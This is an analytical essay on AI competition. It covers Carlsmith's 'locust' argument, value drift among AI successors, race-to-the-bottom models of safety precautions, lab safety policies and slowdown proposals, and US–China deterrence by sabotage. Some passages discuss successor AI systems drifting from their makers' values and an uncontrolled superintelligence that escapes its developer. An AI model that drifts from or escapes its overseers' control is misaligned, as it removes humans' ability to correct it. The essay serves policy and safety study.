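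Much smaller differences in speed would hardly matter. Because the universe is expanding, distant galaxies will always be out of reach, so the race would end after some billions of light years, before a tiny advantage could build up much. If the actors started 10 light years apart and one was faster by a trillionth, they would divide the reachable galaxies about equally. The possible advantage is also limited because a fleet already travelling at 99.9 per cent of the speed of light can gain only another 0.1 per cent, however many galaxies it burns for fuel.

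If burning one galaxy wins ten that the locust would otherwise take, a humane actor has good reason to copy the locust. Copying protects the humane actor's share of the territory but leaves fewer galaxies for anyone to live in. Once burning a galaxy wins less than one, the humane actor will stop, while the locust will continue and gain a little each time.

A paperclip-maker would gain from an agreement that neither side burns anything, but Carlsmith's locusts have no use for unburned galaxies. An agreement to limit weapons would also fail, because the locusts love building weapons. Bargaining might be possible with a more patient locust that cared only about how much it consumed in total, since an agreement to expand slowly would leave it more to consume.

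In answer to a question after the talk, Carlsmith conceded that choosing the rival's values to suit the argument is "a little cheat-sy". It would be surprising if no possible values had an advantage over humane ones. The important question is whether anyone will create an actor with such values, or become one. Carlsmith thinks there may be pressure to become one, because an organisation that comes to value growth for its own sake may outgrow one that values growth only as a means. A company could therefore become somewhat locust-like without anyone intending it.

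### Limits that copying would break

Carlsmith's other examples don't depend on such a strange rival. A person who refuses to lie or steal cannot copy a plan that requires lying or stealing. Someone who objects to suffering or tyranny can copy a plan that depends on them only by causing some of the harm she wants to prevent. Anthropic might have kept its Pentagon business by accepting "all lawful uses", but that would have meant giving up the two limits it was trying to protect.

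A commenter on Carlsmith's *Video and transcript of talk on Can goodness compete* suggests that people use "values" to mean two different things. One is a way of living that helps its holders survive and spread, as a traditional culture does. The other is a goal that may have nothing to do with survival, such as making paperclips. An actor that copies a rival's conduct can keep such a goal more easily than a way of living, because copying changes how the actor lives. Carlsmith finds it unsurprising that the strategy-stealing assumption came from thinkers who judge actions mainly by their results.

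Actors who don't stop to think may have an advantage too. An actor might adopt a plan that causes great suffering because it never asks whether the plan will do so. It would have refused if it had asked, so its advantage comes from a mistake by its own standards. Another commenter worries that a race to launch space probes would reward this kind of haste, and that adding safeguards afterwards might be impossible.

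Humane actors are not necessarily the ones at a disadvantage, since a cruel state may have taboos of its own or a vulnerable population it needs to protect. Carlsmith hopes that the actual rivals will not include any that could exploit a humane actor's limits.

### If defence is easier than attack

Defensive advantage means that holding territory or resources takes much less effort than seizing them. A humane actor could then use a small share of its resources for defence and the rest as it liked. One commenter on Carlsmith's talk puts the chance that defence has the advantage in space at about 80 per cent. Distances are vast and sending forces takes a lot of resources, so whoever arrives first might be able to hold its resources against a much larger attacker. On this estimate, leaving locusts unchecked would lose roughly 20 per cent of the future's value on average.

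The same commenter gives reasons for doubt. The most efficient structures in space might be too big to dodge an attack, and an attacker might be able to set off a destructive chain reaction. The most extreme is vacuum decay, a change in the state of empty space that would spread and destroy everything in its path, including the resources of a holder who could repel every invasion. The commenter guesses a 40 per cent chance that someone could cause it, but does not count it as an ordinary failure of defence because nobody would gain resources from it.

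When another reader asked what supported the 80 per cent figure, the commenter gave only the short argument about distance. The estimate of a 20 per cent loss also seems too low, even if 80 per cent is right. Defence protects what an actor already holds, but a faster rival can still reach unclaimed galaxies first and then defend them just as easily. Defensive advantage therefore helps humane actors most once all territory is claimed, and before then it makes arriving first more valuable.

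### When values and competition come apart

Competition might stop favouring some values over others once actors can plan far enough ahead. At present, people who value hard work may outcompete people who value pleasure. But someone who values pleasure and is patient enough would notice this, work just as hard until there was nothing left to compete for, and enjoy the proceeds afterwards.

In a race for galaxies, an actor with humane values could lose very little by putting off its humane goals until the race is over. A self-copying probe already needs engines, fuel, factories and a great store of technical knowledge. Adding an instruction to build happy societies after the race might slow it by a trillionth, leaving it a hundredth of a light year behind after 10 billion light years. Chance differences in the distances between stars would matter more. The actor would still burn galaxies as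 long as doing so gained more than it used up, but it could stop as unclaimed galaxies ran out.

To copy their rivals' strategies, actors with humane values must see the contest clearly, have the self-control to wait, and hold enough of the frontier to matter at the end. Competition would then favour patience, and we might expect the future to belong to the people who care about it most. Christiano made a similar argument in 2013 for expecting a good future. *Should we expect the future to be good* disputes all three of its premises and concludes that we should be deeply uncertain.

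The hardest condition to meet is that an actor's successors keep its values without much effort on its part. Computers can preserve a written goal almost perfectly, but a new kind of AI may interpret the same words differently, and today's systems have no separate part that contains their goals. An actor that wants its successors to share its values must therefore test each new design, while an actor willing to let any successor hold power can skip the tests.

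Suppose a careless actor doubles its number of AI systems every generation, and 1 per cent of each new generation loses the actor's values. A careful actor prevents all drift, but its tests reduce growth by 2 per cent, so its numbers rise 1.96-fold. After 100 generations, the careful actor has only 13 per cent as many systems as the careless one. About 37 per cent of the careless actor's systems still have its values, which is nearly three times as many systems as the careful actor has in total. In this example, an actor ends up with more loyal systems if it tolerates some drift than if it prevents it, provided that the disloyal systems do not attack the loyal ones.

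History offers weak support for this. Several countries founded colonies that later broke away but still spread the parent country's language and laws much further than it could have alone. The governments that policed their subjects' beliefs most strictly have not become the most powerful. Some loyalty is still necessary, because if an actor's successors share none of its values, their success does nothing to advance those values. Looser control is probably most useful when new territory or new kinds of technology are available, because quick expansion is then most valuable and successors are hardest to test.

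If such pressure continues, a plan to compete now and serve human values later could fail even with well-aligned AI at the start, because the values might change before they were acted on. But a paperclip-maker would face the same problem, since it would have to make sure that every successor still wanted paperclips. A humane actor that could accept many kinds of decent successor would need to do less testing than either a paperclip-maker or a humane actor that insisted on exact copies of itself.

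## Why rivals cut precautions that all would rather keep

If one developer gains time by skipping safety tests, a rival can keep up by skipping them too, but this raises the risk of an accident for everyone. Both developers might prefer that nobody skip the tests. Researchers have built several formal models to explain why they may skip them anyway.

### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster.

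Every team values a disaster at 0, its own success at 1, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its "enmity" towards the rival. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the leading team has a capability of 0.9 and the follower 0.6, both teams know these numbers, and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.8, its score is 0.9 minus 0.8, or 0.1, and the follower can beat it by cutting its own safety to just under 0.5. The follower would then have nearly a 50 per cent chance of a success worth 1, or almost 0.5 on average. If it let the leader win, it would have an 80 per cent chance of an outcome worth 0.5, or 0.4 on average. The follower therefore cuts its safety, and the leader has to do the same.

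The teams stop cutting precautions when the leader's safety reaches 0.6. To win, the follower would now have to cut its own safety below 0.3, and winning at that level is worth no more to it than a 60 per cent chance that the leader succeeds. Neither team can gain by changing its choice alone (a Nash equilibrium), and the chance of disaster is 40 per cent.

The leader's safety level equals its lead in capability divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If the lead were 0.3 and enmity were 1, the leader's safety level would be only 0.3, and the chance of disaster would be 70 per cent. With the same lead, the leader would take every precaution if enmity were 0.3 or less.

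At an enmity of 0.5, both teams would gain from agreeing to take full precautions. The leader's expected result would rise from 0.6 to 1, and the follower's from 0.3 to 0.5. But the leader would have to trust the follower not to cut its safety to just under 0.7 and win.

At an enmity of 1, the follower has no reason to sign, because it gets nothing from the leader's success however safe the leader is. The two teams could still toss a coin and let the winner build the AI with full precautions. Each would then have an expected payoff of 0.5, compared with 0.3 for the leader and nothing for the follower if they race. Bitter rivals may therefore need to share the prize as well as promise to be careful.

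### More rivals, more hostility, more knowledge

The table gives the chance of disaster when μ is 1, calculated from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues. At that value of μ, a team with no capability could match the most capable team by giving up all its safety precautions while the most capable team kept all of its own.

| What teams know | 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 2 teams, enmity 1 | 5 teams, enmity 1 |
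|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 50% | 80% |
| Only their own | 56% | 72% | 67% | 83% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 67% | 83% |

In this model, greater enmity between teams always makes disaster more likely. Adding teams usually does too, except when capability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. With the relative importance of capability (μ) at 5 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3 per cent to 1.3 per cent. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are more teams.

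Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that, in their model, knowing more about capabilities can make teams less safe. Two moderately hostile teams take full precautions if neither knows its own capability or the other's. A team that learns it is weak has a reason to take more risks, and a leader that learns a rival is close behind has a reason to cut its precautions. But secrecy also makes trust and agreements harder to build, which the model leaves out.

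A more recent paper, *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, spreading the same total resources over more firms leads the industry to spend more of them on speed and makes AGI more likely to end in catastrophe when it arrives. Firms can expect to gain from achieving AGI if the market is below a critical size, but in larger markets they race even though achieving it has a negative expected value.

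These models assume that every precaution slows development or uses resources. Some real precautions do very little of either, as with Anthropic's current filters against chemical weapons. The models fit best where safety work takes scarce time, such as when researchers must understand a new system before they use it to build the next.

### When regulation helps

If developers would cut precautions that they all want to keep, a regulator could make them better off by enforcing those precautions. Han, Pereira and colleagues worked out when this is true in *To regulate or not* (2019), using a model of a race with many rounds. Careful developers advance one step a round and take precautions that reduce their payoff. Careless ones skip the precautions and advance faster, but they risk a setback that wipes out their winnings. A third type starts carefully and then copies whatever its opponent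 did in the previous round. In the simulated population, developers tend to imitate whoever is earning the most.

Suppose careless developers move 1.5 times as fast, and the race is short enough that the final prize matters far more than any income along the way. If everyone is careless, the prize arrives 1.5 times as fast, but each developer keeps its winnings only with probability 1 − p, where p is the risk of a setback. The developers are therefore better off all being careless if 1.5 × (1 − p) is greater than 1, which is true when p is below one third.

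Which strategy developers choose depends on how each one performs against a mix of careful and careless opponents. If the two kinds are equally common, a careful developer averages a quarter of the prize, because it shares the prize with careful opponents and loses to careless ones. A careless developer beats careful opponents and shares the prize with careless ones, so it averages three quarters of the prize and earns it 1.5 times as fast. Carelessness is therefore more profitable unless the risk of a setback exceeds 78 per cent.

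| Risk of a setback | What is best for the developers together | What they tend to do | Effect of enforcing precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Carelessness | Carelessness | Slows useful work |
| 33% to 78% | Care | Carelessness | Helps |
| Above 78% | Care | Care | None |

When each race has more than two developers, regulation helps over a wider range of setback probabilities, which can extend up to certainty. A large field of mostly careful developers is likely to include at least one careless developer, and that developer wins the race.

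If the prize is very far off, income from each round matters more than winning, and developers may instead take precautions that cost more than they save, because they fear being caught without them. Han and colleagues conclude that regulators should encourage risk-taking in such cases, for instance by monitoring developers less.

The 33 per cent threshold would be alarming as advice about real AI, because the model measures welfare as the developers' average payoff. In the basic model, only the careless developer suffers from its setback. Han and colleagues found the same thresholds for short races when all the racers share the damage, but a serious AI disaster would also harm people outside the race. Counting their losses makes precautions worthwhile at a much lower risk. The model is more useful for showing that the right policy depends on the length of the race and the size of the risk,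 neither of which regulators can measure well.

### An experiment with people

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested a similar race on volunteers recruited online. Each played a company competing with one rival for "technological supremacy". In every round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last.

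Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people and analysed the choices of 338. The player who went furthest in the race won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players shared the prize. A winner who had made unsafe choices could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The risk rose in proportion to the share of unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group.

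The table shows how often players chose unsafe development after the first round. The last two rows give the points each player could expect from a nine-round race, the average length under these rules.

| | 10% maximum risk | 60% maximum risk | 90% maximum risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players analysed | 97 | 105 | 136 |
| Unsafe choices | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| Expected points if both always play safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
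| Expected points if both always play unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |

People chose unsafe development more than half the time, even when two careless players could expect to earn almost nothing. It was tempting because a single unsafe round out of nine was enough to beat an opponent who always played safe. At the highest risk level, that one round brought only a 10 per cent chance of a setback, so the player could expect about 99 points, compared with 59 for playing safe throughout.

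Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would be more careful at a maximum risk of 90 per cent than at 60, and that their general willingness to take risks would affect their choices. Neither prediction held up. Players in a 10 per cent group, which the researchers added later, were less careful. But 69 per cent of them were South African, compared with 23 and 43 per cent in the other groups, and the difference in care was not statistically significant in regressions that controlled for nationality and other traits.

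The researchers found the clearest pattern only when they explored the data afterwards. The odds that a player would play unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just done so. Players may have been retaliating or protecting themselves, or some pairs may have been more careless than others throughout. The type of regression the researchers had planned in advance allows for such differences between pairs. It gave an effect less than half as large as a comparable regression without that allowance, and the effect just missed statistical significance.

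The evidence for the claim in the paper's title, that losing makes players careless, is weaker still. Falling behind predicted unsafe choices only after rounds in which both players had been careful, and only when the regression controlled for their first-round choices. In a simpler regression, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more careless. The experiment therefore gives some support to the idea that carelessness spreads between rivals, but rather little to the idea that losing causes it.

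A game played for a few pounds on a screen also differs greatly from a company's decision about a dangerous product. Companies have lawyers, boards and reputations, and they can talk to one another, which the players could not. But the players risked only their own money, and a company whose mistakes would hurt other people has less reason to be careful.

AI systems may eventually make some of these decisions themselves. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), an exploratory study, language models played idealised AI races and differed in how they responded to risk, opponents and their position in the race. Describing the same situation in different but equivalent words could change how a model played later.

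### Promises that depend on competitors

Developers' safety policies show some of the reasoning in the race models. Anthropic had promised to stop training more capable models if it could not make them safe enough, but it dropped the promise in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, one executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

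The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The policy acknowledges that this has not yet happened. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which the company says it cannot commit to following alone.

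Some of its commitments depend explicitly on the state of the race. Anthropic promises to delay development if it has, or will soon have, a model that could automate its research staff or greatly speed up AI progress, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match that model. The delay would last until Anthropic has a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained, but the promise lapses if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. This is close to how the leader behaves in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, where a longer lead results in more safety. With OpenAI and Google so close, the promise may never apply.

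The change was only partly a retreat. GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, had a "rather negative" initial reaction to the new policy, but its analysis, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, says that Anthropic did not lower any of its existing safeguards. Anthropic also promised to match competitors' safeguards if they were more effective and would cost about the same. If it relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous anyway, its board and an independent trust must both approve the decision to go ahead.

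The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* says the company may relax its safeguards if another developer releases a highly dangerous system without comparable protections. OpenAI must first confirm the release, announce the change to its safeguards, and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

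Two companies that both followed OpenAI's rule could not push each other to cut precautions, because each would have to stay safer than the other. But a third company that ignored safety might give both a reason to relax their precautions. These policies make a careful company less likely to start a race to cut precautions, but more likely to join one.

### Calls to slow down together

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that eventually gathered 1,386 signatures. It warns that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. It adds that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories ask the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately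 pace the frontier of automated AI development".

The chief scientists of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta AI and Thinking Machines all signed, as did Amodei and Ilya Sutskever, who heads Safe Superintelligence. Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that Anthropic also endorsed the statement as a company. The signatories asked for the ability to slow down later, but they didn't commit themselves or their employers to slowing down now.

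Amodei went further in September, arguing that companies had to slow down how fast they improved AI. He had seen little sense in the 2023 calls for a pause because researchers could not learn much about dangerous models from the weak ones of the time. By 2026 he thought that an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if companies used the time for alignment.

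Amodei's plan has three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has, developers in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits, and their governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian states. He committed Anthropic to the first step immediately, but the other two require the cooperation of people Anthropic does not control.

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) combined proposals for legislation with the six-week training delay, from November to January, and the 14-day wait before new models help with AI research. Amodei suggests that the law should require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

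These measures may cause little delay. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, explains that this is because the company's research continues in the meantime, though he thinks the estimate is slightly too low. The 14-day wait would have a larger effect if Anthropic kept to it with every new model. Lifland expects it would then delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. He estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by about three and a half to five months.

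Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, calculate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They explain that waiting has a limited effect because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. They conclude that Amodei's proposals would not gain the year or two he hopes for. They used the AI Futures Project's own model, so their result is not independent confirmation, but their explanation doesn't depend on the exact figures.

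If a six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only a few days, Anthropic presumably loses little ground in the race. The delay is therefore weak evidence that a company can restrain itself seriously and stay competitive. Lifland counts in the delay's favour that Anthropic might learn something useful about how to run a waiting period. The mathematician Olle Häggström is more critical. In September he compared Amodei's plan to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After seeing the 14-day offer, Häggström (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that he should have said 85 rather than 50.

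### Whether talk of a race creates one

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that describing AI development as a race could be dangerous, by discouraging cooperation and encouraging people to cut corners. Han and colleagues likewise acknowledge that rhetoric about the race, and about how close the finish is, might strongly affect the outcome, though their model doesn't include this rhetoric.

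In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, if hostile language raised enmity from 0.5 to 1 in the two-team example, the chance of disaster would rise from 40 to 70 per cent without any change in the technology. Rhetoric can also change what each side expects the other to do, and how much that matters depends on the kind of game they are playing.

*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, challenges the common argument that "if we don't build it, they will". In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by being careless, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both were careful. Whether an AI race fits this description depends on how dangerous carelessness is.

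In the short race of Han and colleagues, a developer facing a careful rival gets half the prize if it is careful too. If it is careless, it gets the whole prize 1.5 times as fast, but with probability p it suffers a setback and loses the prize. Carelessness is the better choice if 1.5 × (1 − p) is greater than a half, which is true when p is below 67 per cent. When p is between 33 and 67 per cent, the race is a prisoner's dilemma, and the developers will not end it by reassuring each other.

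Above 67 per cent, a developer does best to be careful if it is confident its rival will be, and it cuts precautions only if it expects the rival to cut them. Claims that a race is inevitable could then start one, and a believable promise to be careful might be enough to prevent it.

Losing to a careless rival need not be the worst outcome either. In this model a careful loser gets nothing, so a developer facing a careless rival always does better by being careless too. But if a careless rival's disaster would kill everyone, a developer that joins the race could die from its own disaster as well as its rival's. It should join only if its involvement makes the winner safer on average, which each developer may easily believe about itself.

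There is little evidence on how describing AI development as a "race" affects behaviour. Fernández Domingos and Han told every participant to compete for technological supremacy, so their results cannot show whether people would have been more careful with neutral instructions. And companies would still compete for customers, staff and investors even if everybody stopped using the word "race".

### Who gains from a slower race

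A company near the front could benefit from a slowdown that applied to everyone, because it would keep its position, spend less on the next model, and have more time to sell the current one. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suggests that companies have commercial reasons to talk about slowing down, since spending billions on a race for the most capable models may not be the best sales pitch.

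Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, relays a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on news of the training delay. One morning's trading proves very little, especially in a stock that had fallen below its offer price the week before, but the rise suggests that investors did not see the delay as a costly sacrifice.

A commercial motive doesn't make the warning false, and some signers of the July statement are researchers with no obvious gain from slower progress. A company's sincerity is better judged by what it gives up when others give up nothing. Anthropic has offered to wait 14 days, far fewer than the 60 to 90 it wants the law to require. That offer could come from a company that cares only about its image or from one that sincerely believes it would lose the race by waiting longer alone, and Anthropic's conduct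 so far doesn't show which it is.

Amodei claims that Anthropic's presence in the race improves other companies. When new recruits say they chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. If so, competition for staff may raise standards even where competition for customers lowers them. However, Amodei runs the company that this claim favours, and he admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic draws other companies into the race towards superintelligence as well as the race for higher standards, and that the standards are still "woefully inadequate".

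### What agreement would require

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, teams choose their precautions separately and cannot make binding agreements. Real developers can publish their practices, sign contracts, admit inspectors and ask governments to enforce common rules. So when senior people at rival companies publicly say they want the means to slow down, the race models probably make coordination look harder than it is.

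John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed the July statement because it helps establish "common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. Each company now knows that people at the others share its worry, and that the others know this too. This is valuable if companies would be careful once they trusted one another, but it does much less if each would still gain by cheating, because they would then also need a way to detect and punish it.

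Outside evaluators could supply part of that. They might also avoid the danger that Armstrong and colleagues found in shared knowledge, if they told competitors whether a company was keeping its safety promises but not how close it was to its next breakthrough. The two would be hard to separate, because a company that suddenly triples its security might reveal that it has something worth stealing.

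Competition law is another obstacle, because it generally forbids companies to agree among themselves to limit what they produce. Amodei notes that some useful forms of coordination would need government support. Even a perfect agreement among American companies would leave out Chinese companies. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, so the two governments would probably have to agree.

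## How rivalry between states could lead to sabotage, war or settlement

If the American and Chinese governments cannot agree on how to limit AI, either might try to stop the other's projects by force. A war would badly harm both, and they could avoid that harm by settling on the terms it was likely to produce. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon gave two main reasons why states sometimes fight anyway. They hide or exaggerate their strength, and they may be unable to promise credibly that they will keep an agreement. Robert Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), put more weight on the second reason. He showed that a large, rapid shift in power can cause a war even when neither side is mistaken about anything.

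### Wars that both sides expect to win

Suppose two states dispute a territory that will yield an income of 10 a year for ten years, or 100 in all. A war would cost each side 10 and give the winner all the income. A state with a 60 per cent chance of winning can expect 50 from fighting, and its rival can expect 30. Any split that gives the stronger state between 50 and 70 is better for both than war.

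No such split exists if the two sides disagree enough about who would win. If the weaker state wrongly puts its chance of winning at 70 per cent, it expects 60 from fighting, so the two states together demand at least 110 from an income of 100. Comparing evidence may not resolve the disagreement, because each state has a reason to bluff and revealing a real advantage may destroy it. For example, if a state proved it could break into its rival's missile controls, the rival would learn what to repair.

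Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that AI makes such mistakes more likely. Nobody can count AI the way they count planes or missiles, and tests of its abilities are imprecise. A state might also enter a confrontation without knowing that its enemy had already compromised its computers. They also argue that a race could push nuclear powers, especially weaker ones that are falling behind, to let machines decide when to launch. Several governments have recently given assurances that they won't do this, but the Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating the decision.

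### Why a rising state cannot promise moderation

Now suppose both states know the exact odds, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of their combined power. One state has 40 per cent of that power today and will have 80 per cent in a year. It offers its rival 60 per cent of the income for all ten years and would keep 40 per cent. Both would gain, because the declining state would get 60 instead of the 50 it expects from war, and the rising state would get 40 instead of 30.

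But the rising state will not want to keep its promise. After a year, when 90 of the income remains, keeping the promise would bring it another 36, while fighting would bring it 62 (80 per cent of 90, minus 10).

| | Declining state gets | Rising state gets |
|---|---|---|
| War now | 50 | 30 |
| 60–40 split for all ten years | 60 | 40 |
| 60–40 split for one year, then war | 14 | 66 |
| All of the first year's income to the declining state, then the best bargain it could hope for | 38 | 62 |

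Even the last of these leaves the declining state worse off than fighting now, so it attacks, although both states would prefer the 60–40 split to war. This is the commitment problem, in which a party whose power is rising cannot credibly promise to keep today's terms.

The declining state will have a reason to attack unless it is assured of getting at least 50, however weak it becomes. The 60–40 promise would be credible if the rising state could not gain by breaking it. That would be true if the rising state's share of power stopped growing at 51 per cent, or if its losses from fighting a later war were 36 instead of 10.

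A slower rise would also help prevent war. Suppose that after each year the declining state could get only what it would win by fighting. If its rival gained four percentage points a year, the rival could prevent a war in the first year by handing over 9.6 of the 10 units of income available that year, and less in later years. If the rival gained 40 points in one year, it would have to hand over 42 units, far more than the 10 available.

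### AI leads and nuclear weapons

A lead in AI could produce this kind of rapid shift if AI began to speed up its own development. In the extreme case, the leader would gain a decisive strategic advantage and its rival's share of power would fall almost to nothing. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, expect that Russia, for example, would not be reassured by American promises that a superintelligence was only for peaceful use.

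Nuclear weapons may prevent the extreme case by ensuring that a later war would still be very destructive. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Fearon argues that AI will neither make a disarming first strike reliable nor provide a perfect defence against missiles. A defender can use decoys, move its weapons at random and disconnect its controls from outside networks, and an attacker can never rehearse the real operation. If he is right, a state far ahead in AI still could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival, so the rival would have much less reason to strike first.

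Karl Mueller points out in the same volume that fear of a disarming strike could provoke an attack even if the strike were technically impossible, because leaders act on what they believe. Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage disagree there about whether a faster race is more dangerous. Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period in which rivals must guess at each other's abilities, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Brundage thinks speed itself is the danger, because it makes developers cut corners. In Fearon's terms, a fast race would leave less time for misjudging a rival's strength but would make the shift in power more abrupt. So even if Kreps is right that a faster race would reduce miscalculation, it might not lower the overall risk of war.

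*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how the United States could promise not to use a decisive lead against its rivals. A rival that was sure the United States would gain such a lead and use it would be hard to convince. In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney suggests that the United States could build its AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block attempts to create a successor without the same rule. The rival would need a way to check this inside America's most secret systems, and Delaney doubts that Washington would accept such a tight constraint.

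*Demonstrating Restraint* argues that reassurance is more likely to work when rivals are uncertain, because it then only has to keep their fear below the level at which they would attack. In the example above, the declining state would prefer to wait if it thought the rising state was more than about 78 per cent likely to keep the 60–40 split. Delaney also notes that even a dominant state might leave a rival alone, because crushing it would use up resources, end profitable trade and perhaps lead to the loss of some of the victor's own cities.

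A leading state's promise of restraint doesn't protect its rivals if it loses control of its own AI. An uncontrolled American superintelligence could be as bad for China as American domination, so China would have a reason to stop the project even if it trusted the United States completely. Progress on alignment would weaken that motive, but it could strengthen the fear of domination, since a state that controls its AI can use it against its rivals.

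### American and Chinese positions in 2026

In September 2026 President Trump declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and said the United States was leading China and would stay ahead. Two years earlier, a commission advising Congress had recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence.

Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. They want the United States to improve AI safety, alone and with others, and to avoid provoking a race. According to Delaney, influential people in China are more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. Yet *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, stresses China's intention to match or surpass the United States through science and technology.

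These accounts are compatible, because a government can compete hard in chips, robots and useful software without believing that the first superintelligence will decide everything. But Chinese leaders could change their minds quickly. If they did so only after an American lead had started growing fast, they would have little time for anything except sabotage or war.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

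Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang built a proposal on these fears in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They expect states to threaten to disable any rival AI project that looks like a bid for dominance, and they want governments to turn such threats into a stable arrangement called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. A state would begin with covert sabotage and could escalate to open cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and then wider hostilities.

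MAIM's name recalls mutual assured destruction, in which states deter a nuclear attack by threatening to retaliate. Under MAIM, they instead threaten to stop a rival's AI project before it succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

To sabotage a rival's AI project, a state would first have to know what the rival was building. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, argue that developers could hide data centres underground or spread the work over many sites, and that outsiders might misjudge even a visible project. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest using the threat of attack to demand inspections. MIRI calls this circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to punish something it has no way of detecting.

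Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the largest data centres are too big and too hot to bury easily, that security at most AI companies is lax, and that intelligence agencies would be spying on them anyway. This is a good argument that rivals could find the projects, but a weaker one that they could tell what the projects can do. Google gave two rather different accounts, six weeks apart, of whether AI was speeding up its research, and a foreign intelligence service would have to decide which to believe.

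Sabotage must also work well enough to matter. MIRI argues that it would only delay a project, because developers can restart training from a saved copy and rebuild what they lose. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr argue in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025) that a state that gave up its project to avoid an attack would lose about as much as from the attack itself.

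The value of dominance makes this objection stronger. If a state thought dominance was worth 100 times the cost of its project, the threat of losing the project would deter it only if sabotage cut its chance of success below 1 per cent. A rival would probably have to threaten targets outside the AI programme as well, which would bring the two sides closer to war.

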